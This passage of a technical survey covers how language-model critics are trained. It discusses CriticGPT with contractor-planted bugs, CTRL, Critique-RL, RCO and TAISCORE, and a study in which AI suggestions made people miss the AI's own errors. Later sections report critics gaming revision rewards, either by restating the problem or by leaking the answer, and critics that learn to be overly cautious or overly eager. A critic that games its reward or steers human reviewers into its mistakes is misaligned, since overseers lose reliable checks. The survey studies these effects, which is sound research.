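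They weighted each revision by its reward minus the average reward of the first answers. If 40% of first answers are right, a correct revision gets a weight of +0.6 and a wrong one gets −0.4, so training makes failed revisions less probable. The more usual method subtracts the average reward of the revisions themselves, so when every revision in a group is right, they all get a weight of zero and the model learns nothing from them. With eight revisions that each have a 95% chance of being right, all eight are right 66% of the time.

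On puzzles about knights who tell the truth and knaves who lie, Llama's first answers were right 5.8% of the time before training. Reinforcement learning on correctness alone raised this to 37.3%, and self-distillation raised it to 80.2%. The gains in mathematics were much smaller. With one training set, accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark reached 52.6% with reinforcement learning and 54.8% with self-distillation. When Llama was rewarded for both its first and second answers, without self-distillation, its first answers to the knights puzzles were right only 35.2% of the time, so learning to use a critique didn't teach it to manage without one.

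When Song and colleagues replaced the critiques with a sentence stating only whether the answer was correct, self-distillation became less effective. So the content of the critiques mattered, though some of that content may have been knowledge that the larger model had and Llama lacked. In another version, Llama learned to predict the critique as well as to earn rewards. It scored 88.0% on the knights puzzles without being trained to imitate any corrected answer.

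*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) introduces SDPO, a method that uses feedback without writing a revision. SDPO works through the original answer token by token (a token is a word or part of a word). At each position, it compares the generator's probabilities for the next token with and without the feedback in its input, then trains the generator towards the probabilities with feedback. In the paper's example, a function returns the numbers from 1 to n and the feedback asks it to leave out n. The probabilities change mainly where the code sets the end of the range, so training leaves most of the function unchanged.

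They tested this on programming problems from LiveCodeBench, using error messages, failed tests and the generator's own successful solutions as feedback. Qwen3-8B scored 27.9% before training. Reinforcement learning on test results alone raised this to 41.2%, imitation of its successful feedback-guided answers to 42.7%, and SDPO to 48.8%. Imitation also reduced performance on other skills the most. It lowered the average of four unrelated scores from 43.5 to 41.4, while SDPO lowered it to 42.4.

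These methods need a generator that can use feedback. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, SDPO did worse than ordinary reinforcement learning. Scheurer and colleagues had seen a similar limit when they asked GPT-3 models to remove particular offensive words from a sentence. The smallest model produced exactly the right sentence 1.2% of the time, and the largest did so 38.5% of the time.

Feedback on the generator's own attempt can also be more useful than a reference solution. In *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, Kara and Ersoy (2026) compared self-distillation from step-by-step critiques with self-distillation from reference solutions. Accuracy with critiques was 5.27 points higher than with reference solutions, and 16.11 points higher than with reinforcement learning using a right-or-wrong reward. They attribute this to the critiques changing only the tokens where the reasoning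 failed. A reference solution may take a different route from the start, which makes it harder to tell which of the generator's steps were sound.

### The costs of corrections

Scheurer and colleagues found that their annotators took 61.5 seconds on average to compare two summaries, 182.5 seconds to write a critique and 195.5 seconds to write an ideal summary. For text this short, writing a critique takes about three times as long as giving a preference label and almost as long as writing the ideal summary.

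Having a model write the corrections removes most of that cost, but someone or something still has to check them. Bai and colleagues' revisions scored as less harmful with each round, but also less helpful. A generator trained to imitate them would lose helpfulness too, which is one reason to mix in ordinary helpful answers. If a revision introduces an error, a generator trained to imitate it learns the error, and one trained on a preference pair learns to favour the flawed revision over a better answer. Song and colleagues' weighting guards against this only where an automatic checker or a reliable judge can supply the reward.

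A generator also learns the editor's style. In one of D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' pairs, Llama counts two Paris restaurants in a table that lists three. GPT-4-turbo corrects the number but adds a remark about the city's "iconic status as a culinary capital". Training on that pair rewards the remark along with the correct count.

Misra and colleagues wanted the generator to learn style, but it sometimes learned a style without learning when to use it. After training on edits from users who wanted different formats for different kinds of article, one model wrote a summary as questions and answers for a user who wanted foreshadowing and emojis. It wrote ordinary prose for a different user, who wanted questions and answers.

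## Critics trained on human critiques and ratings

People can't critique or correct every answer a generator writes, so developers train a critic on a limited number of human critiques and ratings, and the critic can then review many more answers. OpenAI published a method in 2022 that trains the critic to imitate human critiques, and another in 2024 that trains it to write critiques that people rate highly.

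### Imitating human critiques

Saunders and colleagues paid contractors to produce the training data in three rounds, and after each round trained a new model on all the data collected so far.

1. Contractors read a passage, wrote up to eight questions about it and answered them.
2. A model trained on those answers wrote its own. Contractors rated and ranked the model's answers and listed the flaws in each, roughly from most to least serious. Each critique had to describe one specific problem and carry a grade from "minor" to "critical". Contractors usually also rewrote the answer to fix each problem in turn.
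3. A model trained on the first two rounds wrote 8 to 16 critiques of each answer. Contractors marked the helpful ones and could add a better critique of their own.

The second round produced several kinds of training example. If a contractor listed no flaws in an answer, the researchers recorded the verdict "not flawed". Otherwise they recorded the verdict "flawed", the critiques, and the revision for each critique. For the summaries they mainly studied, the final training set had 6,235 answers, 31,279 verdicts, 15,277 critiques, 14,323 revisions and 41,724 judgements of critiques. They also kept a larger set of examples from other summarization and question-answering tasks.

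During supervised fine-tuning, the loss covers only what people supplied, so the model is trained to produce the critique but not the flawed answer in its input. Half of the revision examples omit the critique, so the model also learns to revise without one. Saunders and colleagues trained the generator and critic as a single model so that neither would be more capable than the other. They expected the critic to "know about" any mistake that the generator did.

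People found this model's critiques helpful more often than critiques from similar models not trained to write them, but much less often than human critiques. Imitation also limits what a critic can learn. Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that their model was unlikely to write a critique that no contractor would have written.

### Planted flaws

To test whether a model's critiques helped people find flaws, Saunders and colleagues asked contractors to list as many flaws as they could in summaries of long passages. Some contractors worked alone. Others saw up to eight critiques, sorted by the model's estimate of how helpful each one was, and could click one to copy it into their list. Contractors who saw critiques listed about 50% more flaws.

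That increase alone doesn't show that the critiques were useful, because people might have copied critiques that were wrong. So contractors wrote some of the summaries to mislead, planting a hard-to-spot flaw in each and recording what it was. They later checked whether other people had found the flaw, and judged whether the other critiques were valid.

| | Without model critiques | With model critiques |
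|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 27% | 45% |
| Share of critiques judged valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid critiques per misleading summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Model-written summaries in which people found a flaw | 54% | 78% |
| Average rating of model-written summaries, out of 7 | 5.6 | 4.9 |

The critiques were about equally likely to be valid in both groups, so people weren't just accepting bad ones. Each figure for planted flaws has an uncertainty of about 5 points, so the 18-point gap is about two and a half times its standard error. Even with help, people missed more than half of the planted flaws.

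In an earlier trial, people reported more flaws in summaries when they were shown more model critiques. They reported 0.74 flaws per summary when working alone, 1.06 with four critiques and 1.31 with eight, and took about six minutes in each case.

### Preference labels for critiques

McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT with the same kind of preference labelling that developers use for chat assistants, but their contractors compared critiques instead of answers. For most of the training data, the procedure was:

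1. A contractor edits code that ChatGPT wrote to insert a subtle bug, then describes the bug as if they had found it while reviewing the code.
2. Models write three critiques of the altered code. The contractor's own description serves as a fourth.
3. The same contractor rates all four side by side. The form asks whether each critique mentions the inserted bug, misses any serious problem, includes a nitpick or an invented problem, and is concise. It also asks how good the critique is overall, on a scale of 1 to 7.
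4. A reward model learns to predict the overall rankings.
5. Reinforcement learning trains the critic to write critiques that the reward model scores highly.

Contractors could test each bug on an existing critic as they worked, and they were told to insert bugs that it missed in at least one of three attempts. McAleese and colleagues didn't strictly enforce this rule but found that it made the bugs noticeably harder to spot. They updated the critic twice during the project, so many of the bugs were meant to evade an early version of CriticGPT.

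Suppose a contractor introduced the fault into the file-opening function by replacing a sound path check with `startswith()`. One critique points out that a directory with a similar name would pass the check, and another objects that the function opens files only for reading. The contractor ranks the first critique higher, and the reward model learns to score it higher. This ranking rewards the critic for stating the fault, which a label comparing two versions of the function would not do.

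If all four critiques miss a second bug, the critic can't learn to find it from the ranking. But the person who inserted the first bug wrote one of the four, so at least one always describes a real bug.

### Why contractors inserted bugs

McAleese and colleagues tried the simpler method of having contractors compare critiques of ChatGPT's unaltered code, but two contractors often disagreed about which critique was better. When a critique makes an obscure claim that is hard to check, or leaves out a serious problem that the contractor hasn't noticed either, style has more influence on the ranking. Much of the unaltered code also has no serious bug, so a critic can't learn much from it.

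An inserted bug gives contractors at least one fact to check each critique against. Contractors agreed with each other more on whether a critique mentioned the known bug than on any other question on the form. They also agreed more often on which critique was better overall when the code contained an inserted bug with a description.

In a test judged by GPT-4 instead of human raters, critics trained without inserted bugs were much worse at finding both inserted and natural bugs. McAleese and colleagues suspect the less consistent rankings produced a worse reward model.

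But inserted bugs aren't typical of the mistakes that models make. They were more severe and harder to find than the natural bugs in the researchers' test set, and CriticGPT learned not to mention several types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. The natural bugs may not be typical either, since the test set included only those that a person had already caught.

### CriticGPT's results

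On code with natural bugs, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critique to a human one 63% of the time, and to ChatGPT's equally often. On code with inserted bugs, which resemble CriticGPT's training data, they preferred model critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time.

The human critiques came from contractors with a median of five years' experience in Python. They tended to write shorter reviews than the models, and some didn't know the libraries the code used. McAleese and colleagues think people who would do better could surely be found, but contractors like these were producing ChatGPT's training data.

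OpenAI's announcement emphasises a different result, that people with CriticGPT's help "outperform those without help 60% of the time". This figure also measures preferences between critiques. Contractors preferred critiques written with CriticGPT's help to those written without it in 60.4% of comparisons, slightly less often than they preferred CriticGPT's unedited critiques to human ones.

In another test, McAleese and colleagues looked for mistakes that people had missed. They started with answers from ChatGPT's training data, mostly unrelated to code, that one contractor had rated "flawless". CriticGPT wrote one critique of each answer, and if it reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique in view. In 24% of these reviews, the contractor agreed that the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without a critique, a second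 contractor gave "flawless" answers a similarly poor rating only 6% of the time.

The gap is large, but the two percentages don't measure quite the same thing. The 24% is a share of the answers in which CriticGPT reported a problem, so it doesn't mean that 24% of all "flawless" answers were seriously flawed. Some of the difference probably comes from CriticGPT selecting the answers most worth rechecking, which is itself useful. Some may also come from contractors believing incorrect critiques.

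### Missed bugs and invented bugs

CriticGPT sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist. In one example, it reviewed a program that encrypts messages and correctly warned that the program never checked the authentication tag, which would reveal whether someone had altered a message. It also warned that the program imported its encryption library under the wrong name, but the name was correct.

A critic that reports more problems is more likely to mention the real one, but also more likely to invent one. McAleese and colleagues compare this to the trade-off between recall, the share of real bugs that the critic finds, and precision, the share of its claims that are true. Reinforcement learning alone made CriticGPT more cautious, so its claims were more often true, but on natural bugs its critiques could be less complete than ChatGPT's.

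To adjust the balance, they added a search over possible critiques. A critique consists of quoted passages of code, each followed by a comment. The search forces the critic to start a new quotation even where it would otherwise have stopped. It samples four continuations and keeps the two that the reward model scores highest. It then extends each of those in the same way for three more rounds, which gives 4 + 3 × 8 = 28 critiques in total. From these it picks the one with the highest value of

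reward model's score + m × number of quoted passages

where m sets how much the search favours longer critiques. Suppose a critique with two comments scores 1.0 and one with five comments scores 0.4. If m is 0.1, the totals are 1.2 and 0.9, and the search picks the shorter critique. If m is 0.3, they are 1.6 and 1.9, and it picks the longer one. Developers can therefore make the critic more thorough or more cautious without retraining it. The version of CriticGPT in most of the published results uses a middle setting, with about four comments per critique.

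The best setting depends on what the critique is for. When a generator uses critiques to revise its answers, missed bugs tend to lower the fix rate, and invented bugs can raise the break rate. The break rate matters more when most answers start out right. For human labelling, McAleese and colleagues say they don't know which balance is best. Finding out would mean collecting labels and training a generator separately at each setting, which they considered too expensive.

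Pairing CriticGPT with a person improved the trade-off between completeness and false or trivial complaints. Some contractors started with CriticGPT's comments already filled in, and they often deleted comments but added them less often. The resulting critiques were about as complete as CriticGPT's own and had fewer nitpicks and invented bugs, though still more than critiques by people working alone.

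Researchers have since looked for ways to check critiques without asking a person to rate each one. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) tests several on a small sample. One measures how much a model's critique overlaps with a human critique of the same answer. Low recall means the model missed points the person made, and low precision means it made points the person didn't. This measure would wrongly penalise a critic for finding a real problem that the person overlooked.

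Human critiques can also improve models that rank answers. *EnGRICH* (2026) uses 60,000 preference labels to train a reward model that writes critiques. Adding human critiques for 3,000, 6,000 and then 12,000 of the pairs steadily improved the model's benchmark results and the quality of its critiques.

### From good critiques to good training data

Both of OpenAI's methods train the critic to write critiques that people consider good, but neither rewards a critique for leading to a good revision. CriticGPT's comment on the file-opening function could earn a high rating for identifying the fault, even though its suggested repair was incomplete. Saunders and colleagues had their model revise answers using its own critiques, but only as a test after training. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) found that the critiques people prefer don't always lead to the revisions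 they prefer.

McAleese and colleagues wanted critiques to improve human labelling, but they didn't train a generator on labels made with CriticGPT's help. They assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better generator, and warned that this assumption could fail if critics introduce consistent biases into the labels.

McAleese and colleagues tested whether critiques improve human labels. They collected pairs of programs for difficult competition problems, with one program in each pair passing its tests and the other failing. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the one that passed, without running either. Showing them an early critic's comments on both programs made no significant difference. The researchers suspect that the critic had too little computation for the task, because ChatGPT needed many attempts to produce one correct program, while the critic wrote only one critique of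 each program.

Saunders and colleagues had the same difficulty with summaries. Before testing whether critiques helped people find flaws, they tested whether critiques helped people compare answers, using the combined judgement of five unassisted people as the standard. Human-written critiques significantly improved the comparisons, but the improvement from model-written critiques was too small to distinguish from noise.

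In both studies, model critiques helped people find flaws but didn't measurably help them choose the better of two answers. These null results come from early critics, so they don't rule out a benefit from stronger ones. But showing that a critic finds bugs isn't enough to show that it improves preference labels.

### When assistance passes on the AI's mistakes

More recent evidence shows that AI assistance can make people worse at catching the AI's errors. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Sampura Research, reports 35,613 judgements from 416 people recruited online. They answered 3,957 questions, including whether a chatbot's message was deceptive, whether a household robot should refuse a task, and which of two replies a user had preferred. Three people answered each question in each condition, and the study used their most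 common answer.

The researchers tested two kinds of assistance. In one, Claude Sonnet 4.6 suggested up to three answers in random order, with a short reason for each. In the other, Gemini 3 Flash split the question into smaller ones and filled in the answers it was confident about, which people could edit.

| | Alone | With Sonnet's suggestions | With Gemini's subtasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all questions | 62.5% | 61.7% | 64.5% |
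| Accuracy where Sonnet was wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% | not compared |
| Accuracy where Gemini was wrong | 36.2% | not compared | 21.8% |

Sonnet's suggestions hardly changed people's overall accuracy, because a 7.3-point gain on the questions Sonnet got right offset a loss on the questions it got wrong. But people are most useful as a check on the AI when it is wrong, which Sonnet was on 34.7% of the questions. The questions that people got right and Sonnet got wrong made up 12.7% of all questions when people worked alone, and about 7% when they had its suggestions.

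The AI assisted by suggesting answers to the question that the person was supposed to judge, or to parts of it, whereas a critic would point out faults that the person could check.

In one conversation, for example, a chatbot gave a user an answer about eating disorders that assumed the user was male, then claimed to have no information about the user's gender. The dataset labels that claim as deceptive, and all three people working alone agreed. Sonnet suggested "not deceptive", reasoning that the chatbot really did lack the information, and listed "deceptive" as an alternative. Two of the three people who saw these suggestions chose "not deceptive". A critic reviewing the answer "not deceptive" would instead have had to look for problems with it, such as the fact that the chatbot's claim contradicted its earlier reply.

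Offering the right answer as an alternative did little to prevent such mistakes. In the deception dataset, when Sonnet ranked a wrong answer first but also listed the right one, people who picked one of its suggestions chose the right one only 11% of the time. They couldn't see the ranking, so they weren't following it. Sonnet's reasons for the wrong answer may have persuaded them, or they may have made the same mistake independently.

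The study can't establish how much of the drop the assistance caused. Shi and colleagues have no record that they assigned people to conditions at random. They also judged whether Sonnet was right from the answers it gave alone, not from the suggestions people saw, and on two datasets it could search the web only when answering alone. Assistance also helped a lot on some tasks. Both kinds raised accuracy on questions about bias by more than 30 points.

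Critics could still cause a similar problem if people stop looking for flaws themselves. In Saunders and colleagues' experiment, people with help from the model listed about 50% more flaws than people without it, but they wrote only about half as many critiques of their own, and the rest came from the model. They may have searched less carefully, or the model may have listed flaws they would have found anyway. To tell which, one would have to compare how often people with and without help find flaws that the critic missed.

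Shi and colleagues suggest asking people for their own judgement before showing them any advice. In code review, contractors would write their own comments first and then read the critic's. The contractors who worked with CriticGPT instead started from a review that already contained its comments.

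## Critics rewarded when the revision succeeds

CriticGPT was rewarded for critiques that people rated highly. A more direct test of a critique is to give it to a generator, let the generator revise its answer, and check whether the new answer is right. If the check is automatic, developers can reward the critic for correct revisions without anyone reading its critiques.

Xie and colleagues built a training method called CTRL on this idea. For a programming problem x, a first program y<sub>0</sub>, a critique c and a revised program y<sub>1</sub>, the quantity to maximise is:

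J = E[R(y<sub>1</sub>)], where y<sub>0</sub> ~ π(· | x), c ~ Q(· | x, y<sub>0</sub>) and y<sub>1</sub> ~ π(· | x, y<sub>0</sub>, c)

R is 1 if a program passes all its unit tests and 0 otherwise, and E averages over the problems and both models' random sampling. So J is the probability that the revised program passes. Training changes only the critic. The method needs only the generator's outputs, so the generator could be a model whose weights the developers can't access.

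### Imitation first, then reward

An untrained critic seldom earns this reward. When Qwen2.5-Coder, a 32-billion-parameter model, critiqued its own programs for CodeContests, a set of hard competition problems, the pass rate rose only from 7.88% to 8.36%. Its critiques raised the rate to 11.76% when it could also see the results of running the programs. Giving the generator the raw test results without a critique raised the rate only to 8.97%.

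In its first stage, CTRL therefore trains the critic to imitate critiques written with test results in view:

1. The generator writes a program, and the researchers run it on the unit tests.
2. They turn the outcome into a hint. If the program passes, the hint recommends brief positive feedback. If it fails completely, the hint recommends starting again. Otherwise the hint gives the error message, or the input, the expected output and the actual output.
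3. The critic writes a critique with the hint in view. The researchers discard critiques that mention the hint.
4. Supervised fine-tuning trains the critic to write the remaining critiques without seeing the hints.

The second stage is reinforcement learning. The critic writes eight critiques of the same program, the generator revises the program once for each critique, and the tests determine the eight rewards. Each critique then gets a score relative to its group:

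A<sub>i</sub> = (R<sub>i</sub> − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Suppose two of the eight revisions pass. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the two successful critiques get +1.73 each and the other six get −0.58. Training makes the successful critiques more probable and the others less probable. Because all eight critiques concern the same program, they don't score higher just because the problem is easy.

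### Why the reward is noisy

The reward depends on two random steps, which are sampling a critique from the critic and sampling a revision from the generator. Suppose a good critique leads to a passing program 30% of the time and a poor one 10% of the time. With one revision for each, the good critique gets the higher reward in 27% of comparisons, the poor one does in 7%, and they tie in the other 66%.

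A group again provides no training signal when all its rewards are the same. If each critique of a program has a 10% chance of producing a revision that passes, all eight revisions fail 43% of the time. When a revision passes, the reward applies to the whole critique, so it doesn't distinguish the sentences that helped from those that didn't.

CTRL handles this by collecting a lot of data. With eight critiques for each of four programs on 18,820 problems, one pass through the training set involves about 600,000 critiques, each with its own revision and test run. Another approach is to have the generator revise several times from the same critique and average the results. With five revisions per critique, the good critique in the example would score higher than the other 66% of the time and lower 10% of the time.

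### Results on programming problems

The table shows how Qwen2.5-Coder's programs for CodeContests fared with different critics. The middle columns are shares of all programs after one revision.

| Critic | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Pass rate, one revision | Pass rate, five revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 7.88% | – |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, untrained | 2.30% | 1.82% | 8.36% | 9.21% |
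| Qwen2.5-Coder, imitation only | 3.52% | 3.03% | 8.36% | – |
| GPT-4o | 4.85% | 2.06% | 10.67% | 12.48% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, both CTRL stages | 4.73% | 0.85% | 11.76% | 16.24% |

Imitation alone made the critic's verdicts more accurate but didn't improve the pass rate, because the extra programs fixed and the extra programs broken cancelled out. Reinforcement learning increased the number fixed and greatly reduced the number broken. GPT-4o's critiques fixed slightly more programs than the fully trained critic's but broke more than twice as many.

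Because revision rarely breaks a correct program, repeating it is also worthwhile. The process stops when the critic judges a program correct, and after five rounds the share of programs turned from right to wrong was still 0.85%. Xie and colleagues had trained the critic only on single revisions.

Gains on easier problems were smaller. One revision raised the pass rate from 30.54% to 33.21% on LiveCodeBench and from 77.83% to 78.84% on MBPP+, a set of basic programming tasks. Further rounds added almost nothing. The critic also prompted larger rewrites than self-critique did, and some of the new programs were slow. On LiveCodeBench, 16.61% of the revised programs timed out, compared with 10.54% of the originals.

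### Too cautious or too eager

CTRL's reward depends only on whether the revised program passes, so the critic's verdict matters only through its effect on the revision. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, tested what a critic learns from rewards of this kind. They trained critics based on Qwen2.5-3B on GSM8K, with a generator that they had already taught to follow critiques, and tried three rewards:

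| Outcome of the revision | Is the revision right? | Change in correctness | Bonus for corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong to right | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Right to right | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Right to wrong | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Wrong to wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first two rewards made the critic too cautious. It learned to leave right answers alone, but the fix rate hardly improved. These rewards probably had similar effects because, for any starting answer, they differ only by a constant and so rank critiques of that answer identically. The third reward made the critic change answers too readily, which raised the fix rate but did little to lower the break rate. With every reward, the critic became better at judging either right answers or wrong ones, and worse at judging the other kind.

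For example, suppose two-thirds of answers start out right, the critic can't tell which, and urging a change fixes 20% of wrong answers and breaks 15% of right ones. Under the first reward, always endorsing the answer earns 0.67 on average and always urging a change earns 0.63, so the critic learns to endorse. Under the third reward, endorsing earns 0.13 and urging a change earns 0.18, because breaking a right answer lowers the reward by only 0.2. A critic that could tell right answers from wrong ones would do better than either policy, but these rewards encourage it to learn this only indirectly.

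Critique-RL therefore rewards the verdict separately. Let r<sub>verdict</sub> be 1 if the critic's verdict agrees with the checker and 0 otherwise, and let r<sub>revision</sub> be 1 if the revision is right and 0 otherwise. The two stages maximise:

- Stage 1: r<sub>verdict</sub> − β D<sub>KL</sub>, which penalises moving away from the critic as it was after supervised fine-tuning
- Stage 2: r<sub>revision</sub> + β<sub>1</sub> r<sub>verdict</sub> − β<sub>2</sub> D<sub>KL</sub>, which penalises moving away from the critic as it was after stage 1

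The critic first learns to judge answers, then learns to write helpful critiques, while the second and third terms keep its judgement from deteriorating. Xi and colleagues compared this with CTRL's method, retrained on the same mathematics problems. The generator and critic in the table are both versions of Qwen2.5-7B. AQuA is a set of multiple-choice algebra problems.

| Critic | MATH | GSM8K | AQuA | Verdict accuracy on MATH |
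|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.74% | 75.66% | 63.39% | – |
| Imitation only | 51.84% | 78.77% | 59.45% | 67.59% |
| CTRL's method | 53.86% | 81.35% | 64.96% | 71.42% |
| Critique-RL | 58.40% | 87.72% | 65.75% | 85.20% |

Critiques also helped more than using the same number of model outputs for extra answers. When Xi and colleagues trained the generator directly by reinforcement learning, it scored 49.78% on MATH, or 52.39% when taking the most common of three answers. Producing an answer, a critique and a revision also takes three outputs, and this method scored 58.40%.

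Having both rewards seems to matter more than the order of the stages. In tests with the 3B model on MATH, the full method reached 48.6%. Skipping stage 1 lowered this to 47.6%, removing the stage 2 terms that protect the verdict lowered it to 47.3%, and stopping after stage 1 lowered it the most, to 45.9%. When a perfect checker supplied the verdicts, Critique-RL's critics still led to better revisions than other critics did, so their advantage doesn't come only from better verdicts.

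*RefCritic* (Tang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) rewards revisions only when there is something to correct. The critic receives a reward of 1 for a correct verdict. If it correctly flags a wrong answer, it also receives a second reward equal to the fraction of several revisions that are right. It can't get the second reward by approving a right answer, or when it judges a wrong answer correct and a revision happens to fix it.

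They trained the critic first on verdicts alone and then on both rewards. On problems from the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, Qwen2.5-14B initially scored 14.4%. Revising with an imitation-trained critic raised this to 15.0%. Training the critic on verdicts raised it to 18.5%, and adding the revision reward raised it to 21.2%. With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a stronger reasoning model, the revision reward added 1.2 points on the same problems and slightly lowered accuracy on two other sets. The revision reward came with additional training, which may account for some of the gains.

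*ProCrit* (2026) combines the same two kinds of reward for a critic that checks whether posts with images are sarcastic. Feedback that leads to no observable improvement counts as neutral, which is meant to stop the critic from learning to give generic advice. *ReCrit* (2026) also sets a separate reward for each of the four outcomes, but it trains the model that responds to the feedback, not the critic.

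### Tasks without an automatic checker

Unit tests can't determine whether a summary or a story has improved, so the reward has to come from another source. For summaries of news articles, Xi and colleagues used a reward model to score the original and the revision. The critic's reward was the revision's score, plus a bonus for predicting the original's score closely. Summary scores rose from 19.69 to 19.94 with an untrained critic and to 20.81 with a trained one. But the same reward model produced both the training reward and the test scores, so the gain could partly reflect biases in that model.

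RCO, the method in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, uses preference judgements instead of scores. The critic writes four critiques of an answer, and the generator writes five revisions from each critique. A judge, Qwen2.5-72B, compares each revision with the original answer twice, with the order swapped. A critique's reward, called its utility, is the share of its ten comparisons that the revisions win, with ties counting as half.

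RCO thus brings preference judgements back into training, but the judge compares answers rather than critiques. Comparing critiques is difficult, as OpenAI's contractors found with critiques of ordinary code.

RCO's training resembles DPO, with a critique's utility as the reward. If the penalty strength β is 0.5, a critique with a utility of 0.9 should become 2.7 times more probable relative to one with a utility of 0.4. RCO uses all four critiques to estimate the term that cancels out in DPO's pairwise comparisons, then minimises the squared error between the critic's actual and ideal log-probabilities. The critic can therefore learn how much better one critique is than another, while DPO teaches only their order.

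RCO worked better than training on preferences between critiques. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the critic, GPT-4 preferred the revisions to the originals 75.8% of the time before training and 84.3% after RCO. Training the critic with DPO on the judge's preferences between critiques instead lowered the figure to 72.9%. RCO also did better on GSM8K, whose questions have known answers. The generators' average accuracy there was 42.1% before revision, 58.1% with the untrained critic, 60.8% with the DPO critic and 71.0% with the RCO critic.

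### Deciding whether the critique deserves the credit

A capable generator may improve its answer regardless of the critique. In the RCO experiments, revisions made without any critique beat the original answers 72.6% of the time. This doesn't bias the comparison between critiques of the same answer, because they all benefit from it. But even a vague or mistaken critique will usually earn a high reward.

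A critique that Xie and colleagues print shows how a critic could earn full reward despite a false analysis. The problem asks for a function that checks whether every odd position in a list holds an odd number. The submitted program instead returns the sum of some of the list's elements. The critic wrongly says that the program compares each number's parity with that of its position. It then suggests checking directly whether each odd position holds an odd number. This only restates the problem, but a generator that follows it would pass the tests.

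The opposite error occurs when a generator fails to act on a good critique, so the critic being trained gets no reward for it. In *Seq@K* (2026), 48% of Qwen3 Coder Flash's revised programs were identical to the previous version. The share was 6% for DeepSeek V3.2 and zero for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. Even revisions that addressed every point in the feedback often failed because they broke something that had worked. *Feedback Friction* (2025) also found that models resist incorporating feedback, and it ruled out the model's confidence, its familiarity with the data and the complexity of the reasoning as explanations.

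A correct revision may follow a critique that had nothing to do with it. Checking the critique as well as the revision can remove some of these cases. For this reason, *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) keeps a critique for training only if the revision is correct and the critique is relevant and useful as guidance.

Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, build this check into the reward. Their TAISCORE comes from a judge, gpt-oss-120B, which reads the instruction, the original answer, the critique and the revision together. The judge first gives four scores:

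1. Does the critique identify a real and important weakness, specifically enough to act on?
2. Does the revision follow the critique?
3. Does the revision improve the aspect that the critique was about?
4. Do the critique and the revision stay faithful to the instruction?

It then gives an overall score from 1 to 10, which is the reward. Its instructions are to give a low score if the revision improved for reasons unrelated to the critique. As in CTRL, the critic writes several critiques of one answer, the generator revises once for each, and training compares the scores within the group.

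Kim and colleagues used the resulting critics in two ways. They measured how much a single revision improved Qwen3-8B's scores on WritingBench, a benchmark of writing tasks. Separately, they trained Qwen3-8B with DPO to prefer its revised answers to the originals, then tested its first drafts. The critics are also versions of Qwen3-8B unless the table says otherwise. Qwen3-8B scored 72.33 before any revision or training.

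| Critic | Gain from one revision | First drafts after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| No critique | +0.97 | – |
| gpt-oss-120B, untrained | +1.49 | 75.41 |
| Rewarded for the quality of the critique alone | +1.90 | 75.18 |
| Rewarded when the revision is better | +2.11 | 75.63 |
| Rewarded by TAISCORE | +2.78 | 75.96 |
| TAISCORE, with critic and generator trained in turn | – | 76.72 |

About a third of the gain with the TAISCORE critic would therefore have happened without a critique. The rest depended on the critique matching the answer. When the researchers gave each answer a critique the same critic had written for a different answer, the gain was 0.55, less than with no critique.

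TAISCORE leads the simpler reward for a better revision by 0.67 points for a single revision but by only 0.33 after DPO. Kim and colleagues repeated the text generation three times, with standard deviations of about 0.1, but used the same trained model each time, so they didn't measure how much the results vary between training runs. Human raters preferred the TAISCORE-trained generator to the one trained with gpt-oss-120B's critiques on 35 of 49 prompts, with 7 ties. The raters didn't compare it with the generator trained using the simpler reward.

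### Training critic and generator in turn

As a generator improves, some critiques become redundant, while others that were once too hard to follow become useful. Kim and colleagues therefore alternated between training the critic and the generator over three rounds. In each round, they updated the critic on the current generator's answers and revisions, then updated the generator on 2,000 revisions that a judge preferred to the originals. This raised the WritingBench score from 72.33 to 76.72, compared with 75.96 for a single round with the same amounts of training data. Raters preferred the result of alternating training on 36 of 49 prompts, with 8 ties.

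None of Kim and colleagues' comparisons isolates how much of the extra 0.76 points came from updating the critic. Alternation also gives the generator fresh training pairs based on its own latest answers, which could help even if the critic never changed.

Another of their experiments does show that a critic adapts to its generator. They trained three copies of the same critic, each with a different generator, and used each one to produce training data for Qwen3-8B. The copy trained with Qwen3-8B raised the WritingBench score by 3.63 points, while the copies trained with Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B raised it by 2.75 and 2.29.

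*No More Stale Feedback* (2026) trains a critic together with an agent that shops on a simulated website or carries out science tasks in a text-based world. Throughout training, revising with a critique improved the agent's results more than trying again with the same amount of computation, and the relative advantage grew late in training.

### Critiques that give away the answer

If the critic can solve the problem, the surest way to earn a revision reward is to put the answer in the critique. *DeepCritic* (2025) tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B as a critic and instructed it to stop at the first wrong step, but the model often continued to the end and gave the correct answer. Its critiques raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on MATH500 from 74.0% to 80.0%, while those from the paper's own critic raised it to 77.2%. The paper lists the DeepSeek model's result separately because it depended heavily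 on that model's ability to solve the problems.

This may not matter to a user who only wants a correct answer. But a critic trained this way learns to solve problems rather than find faults, so it may be little help when it can't find the answer itself.

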